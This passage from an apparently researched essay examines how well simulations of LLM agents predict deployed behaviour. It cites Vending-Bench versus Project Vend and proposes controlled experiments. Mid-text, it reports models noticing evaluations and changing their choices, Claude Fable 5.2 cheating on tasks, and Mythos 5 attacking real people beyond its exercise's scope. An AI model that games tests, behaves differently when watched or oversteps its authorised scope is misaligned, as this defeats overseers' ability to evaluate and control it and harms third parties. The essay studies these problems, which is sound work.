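These results show that a single sentence in a prompt can produce much of an effect that looks social. However, the researchers picked the five experiments partly because each had a steering prompt or a recognisable purpose, so the results can't tell us how many other published effects would shrink.

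### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can overcome most of these problems. Simulated participants are cheap, and researchers could use them to explore policies that nobody could test on a whole country. The largest test they cite, by Hewitt et al. (2024), covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted their effects with an adjusted correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people who made the same predictions. In another test, Park et al. (2024) gave a model interviews with 1,052 people. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

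Hewitt et al. asked GPT-4 to forecast how people would respond, and Park et al. predicted how individuals would answer questions. Neither result comes from agents interacting in a group, so the accuracy of these forecasts doesn't show that a simulated crowd would riot, trade or spread rumours as people do.

Anthis and colleagues list five weaknesses of models: they vary too little in their answers, misrepresent particular social groups, are sycophantic, reach humanlike answers by means that aren't humanlike, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. The first appears in a game where two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and earn that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below the other player's. Models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

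Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations, for now, mainly for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. This limit is sensible because a simulation that suggests ten hypotheses is useful even if researchers later disprove eight of them, but a government that adopts a policy because simulated citizens liked it has no later test to catch a mistake before the policy takes effect.

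### What changes when agents are the target?

*The PIMMUR Principles* states that its requirements don't apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves in its own right. Some still make sense for predicting what deployed agents will do, but others have to change. A simulation for this purpose needs the same forms of interaction and memory that the agents will have at work. Its agents should have identical profiles if a company plans to run a thousand identical copies, and their prompts should include any steering that the agents' owners will add. On Moltbook, for example, the platform's checklist was a large part of what the agents were responding to. To judge realism, researchers should compare the simulation with records of deployed agents rather than with people.

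A simulation meant to predict what language-model agents do, rather than what people do, should reproduce the eagerness to please that Anthis and colleagues treat as an error. It is still a problem if an agent suspects a test, because it may then behave differently than it would at work.

### When agents suspect a test

Evidence on this question comes mostly from single models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some weakened faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,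 according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model that considers that it might be in a test may still reject or ignore the possibility. The 96% would also be more informative alongside the rate for ordinary work. If the two rates were the same, suspicion of a test wouldn't by itself make the two settings different.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results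 for the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether telling a model it is being tested changes how often it cheats. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from noticing one.

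In a group, one agent's suspicion can reach the rest. If each agent has a probability q of noticing that the world is a simulation, and they notice independently, the probability that at least one of n agents notices is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For 25 agents that each have a 5% chance of noticing, the formula gives a 72% chance that at least one does. That agent may then mention its suspicion in the group chat or in an artifact, which puts it in the input of every agent that reads the text. Copies of one model will often notice the same clues, so the true probability could be lower than 72%, but in runs where one copy notices, many others probably will too.

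A change in individual behaviour can also produce a smaller or larger change in the group. If ten independent agents cheated at Fable 5.2's rates of 34% without the warning and 7% with it, the chance that at least one cheated would fall from 98% to 52%. A fivefold drop in each agent's cheating would therefore only cut the number of groups with a cheat by about half. But if a group changes its behaviour once a fifth of its members do something, the same drop could take it across that threshold. A simulation could then show a stable convention that collapses in deployment. These examples are calculations rather than measurements, and agents in a group may also catch one another's cheating.

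### A simulated shop and a real one

The best way to test a simulation is to compare it with a deployment of similar agents. Andon Labs, which restocked the fridge in Project Vend, had earlier built Vending-Bench, a simulation of a similar business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It orders stock by email and sets the prices, and the software calculates sales from factors such as price, season and weather. In Andon Labs' original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average. One person who tried the same task ended with $844.

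The office shop in Project Vend, run by a newer Claude model, lost money, so the simulation had greatly overstated the likely profits. It had correctly suggested that such an agent could find suppliers, order goods and set prices. Agents in the simulation also sometimes misread delivery dates or forgot orders, as the agent at the Stockholm café seems to have done.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that customers could talk to the agent only in the real shop. Vending-Bench's customers could only buy or not buy, whereas Anthropic's employees could ask for a discount, get one and tell their colleagues how. Being helpful therefore lost the agent a lot of money in the office but none in the simulation. This explanation isn't certain, because the two settings also differed in their models, tools and products, and the real shop was a single case that lasted about a month.

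Andon Labs' second version of the simulation, from late 2025, added suppliers that try to exploit the agent and customers who demand refunds. Running the shop's original model in both versions would help test the explanation. If the model made money in the first and lost money in the second, difficult customers and suppliers would be enough to produce the gap.

A simulation can also get profits wrong but still predict the effect of a change. Suppose a rule that makes the agent check costs before quoting a price raises its simulated profit from $100 to $150, and the same rule takes the real shop from a loss of $50 to breaking even. The simulation overstates profit by $150 with or without the rule, but it correctly predicts that the rule adds $50. A company choosing between two sets of rules may need to predict only the difference in profit between them.

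### A test that affected real people

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another matched case, a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

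Afterwards, AISI built simulated copies of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the behaviour recurred in these copies. As in the original incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

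The harm didn't carry over to the sealed copies, because they contained nobody to attack. This suggests that the internet connection mainly determined whether the model's actions reached real people, and contributed less to its tendency to attack. However, the researchers built the copies after they knew what had happened, and reproducing an incident is easier than predicting one. The incident also involved one agent rather than a group.

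The case also complicates the idea that agents behave well in tests and badly in real use, because the model mistook real people for simulated ones, which may have made an attack seem acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

### What a simulated Moltbook could show

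The main studies of Moltbook compared it with human forums, shuffled versions of its own data, or itself at an earlier date, but none compared it with a controlled copy. Researchers could build one because the platform's instruction files have been archived and anyone can install the software its agents ran on. They could give several thousand simulated agents the same timer and feed, and adjust the agents' starting settings until the number of posts per agent matched the first weeks of real data.

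The copy would then have to reproduce something the researchers hadn't adjusted it to match, such as the low share of links that run both ways or the fall of nearly half in daily posts after the checklist changed around 1 March. If they kept changing the settings until the copy produced that fall too, they would be describing the data rather than predicting it.

Simulating the site without owners would also help with its hardest problem, which is that nobody knows how much people steered the agents. If the simulated agents reproduced the shallow threads but wrote no posts about secret languages, owners would be a likely source of those posts on the real site. This wouldn't prove it, because the real agents also ran on different models, had private files and remembered months of work for their owners.

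### Changing one part of openness at a time

Each of these comparisons changes several things at once. A direct test would keep the agents and their task the same and open a sealed environment one part at a time. The social balance experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles* is a small precedent. Making agents interact had almost no effect by itself. The share of balanced groups fell by 14 percentage points in the version that added varied profiles and by 26 in the version that hid the experiment's purpose. The total drop was also 26 points, which suggests that the second figure includes the first, in which case hiding the purpose contributed about 12 points.

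Suppose groups of ten agents each run a small market of online shops. In the sealed version, the customers and suppliers would be scripted. Five other versions would each open one part of the market.

| Part of openness | Sealed version | Opened version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The researchers' ten agents | Outsiders may add their own agents |
| Resources | A fixed weekly budget | Outside backers decide how much to add each week |
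| Rule-writing | Fees and rules stay fixed | An outside operator can change them |
| Information in | Scripted customer messages | Volunteers write the messages and can haggle |
| Consequences out | The software invents suppliers' replies | Orders go to real suppliers, within a spending limit |

A seventh version would open all five parts, because they may matter only in combination. Haggling does an agent little harm if its budget refills every week, but could shut it down if it depends on backers. Researchers can't vary reset, the sixth part of openness, in the same way, because an open version has only one history. They would need to start many separate groups at once and give each its own customers.

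Ferrarotti and colleagues call for methods that establish causes in groups of agents, and the simplest here is to assign whole groups to versions at random. A common rule of thumb gives the number of groups that each version needs:

groups per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between groups / difference to detect)²

If weekly profit typically varies by $50 between groups and researchers want to detect a difference of $50, each version needs about 16 groups. Seven versions then need 112 groups, or 1,120 agents. Detecting a difference of $25 would take four times as many. Even 16 groups per version is far more than the five runs per version in TerraLingua and the Energy Society, which is one reason to start with a task that is cheap to run.

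Opening the information channel lets in people who write differently from a script and can adapt to the agent. To separate these effects, another version of the experiment could replay messages that real customers had sent to a different group of agents. The messages would still be written by people, but those people couldn't learn, for example, that an agent gives in on the third request. If agents lost money with live customers but not with replayed messages, the likely cause would be the customers' ability to adapt.

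Researchers also need to separate the effects of real consequences from the effects of agents' beliefs about them. One set of groups could place real orders and be told so. A second could place simulated orders and be told so, and a third could place simulated orders but be told, in the same words as the first, that they are real. A difference between the second and third sets would come from what the agents were told, and a difference between the first and third would come from the orders being real. A fourth set, placing real orders but told they are simulated, would complete the design, but the AISI incident is a good reason to leave it out.

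Finally, the researchers should publish the sealed version's predictions before they open anything. Anthis and colleagues recommend this for simulations of people, along with forecasts from human experts. The experts could predict each opened version's profits from a description of the shops. If their predictions were as accurate as the simulation's, the simulation would have added little to what people already knew.
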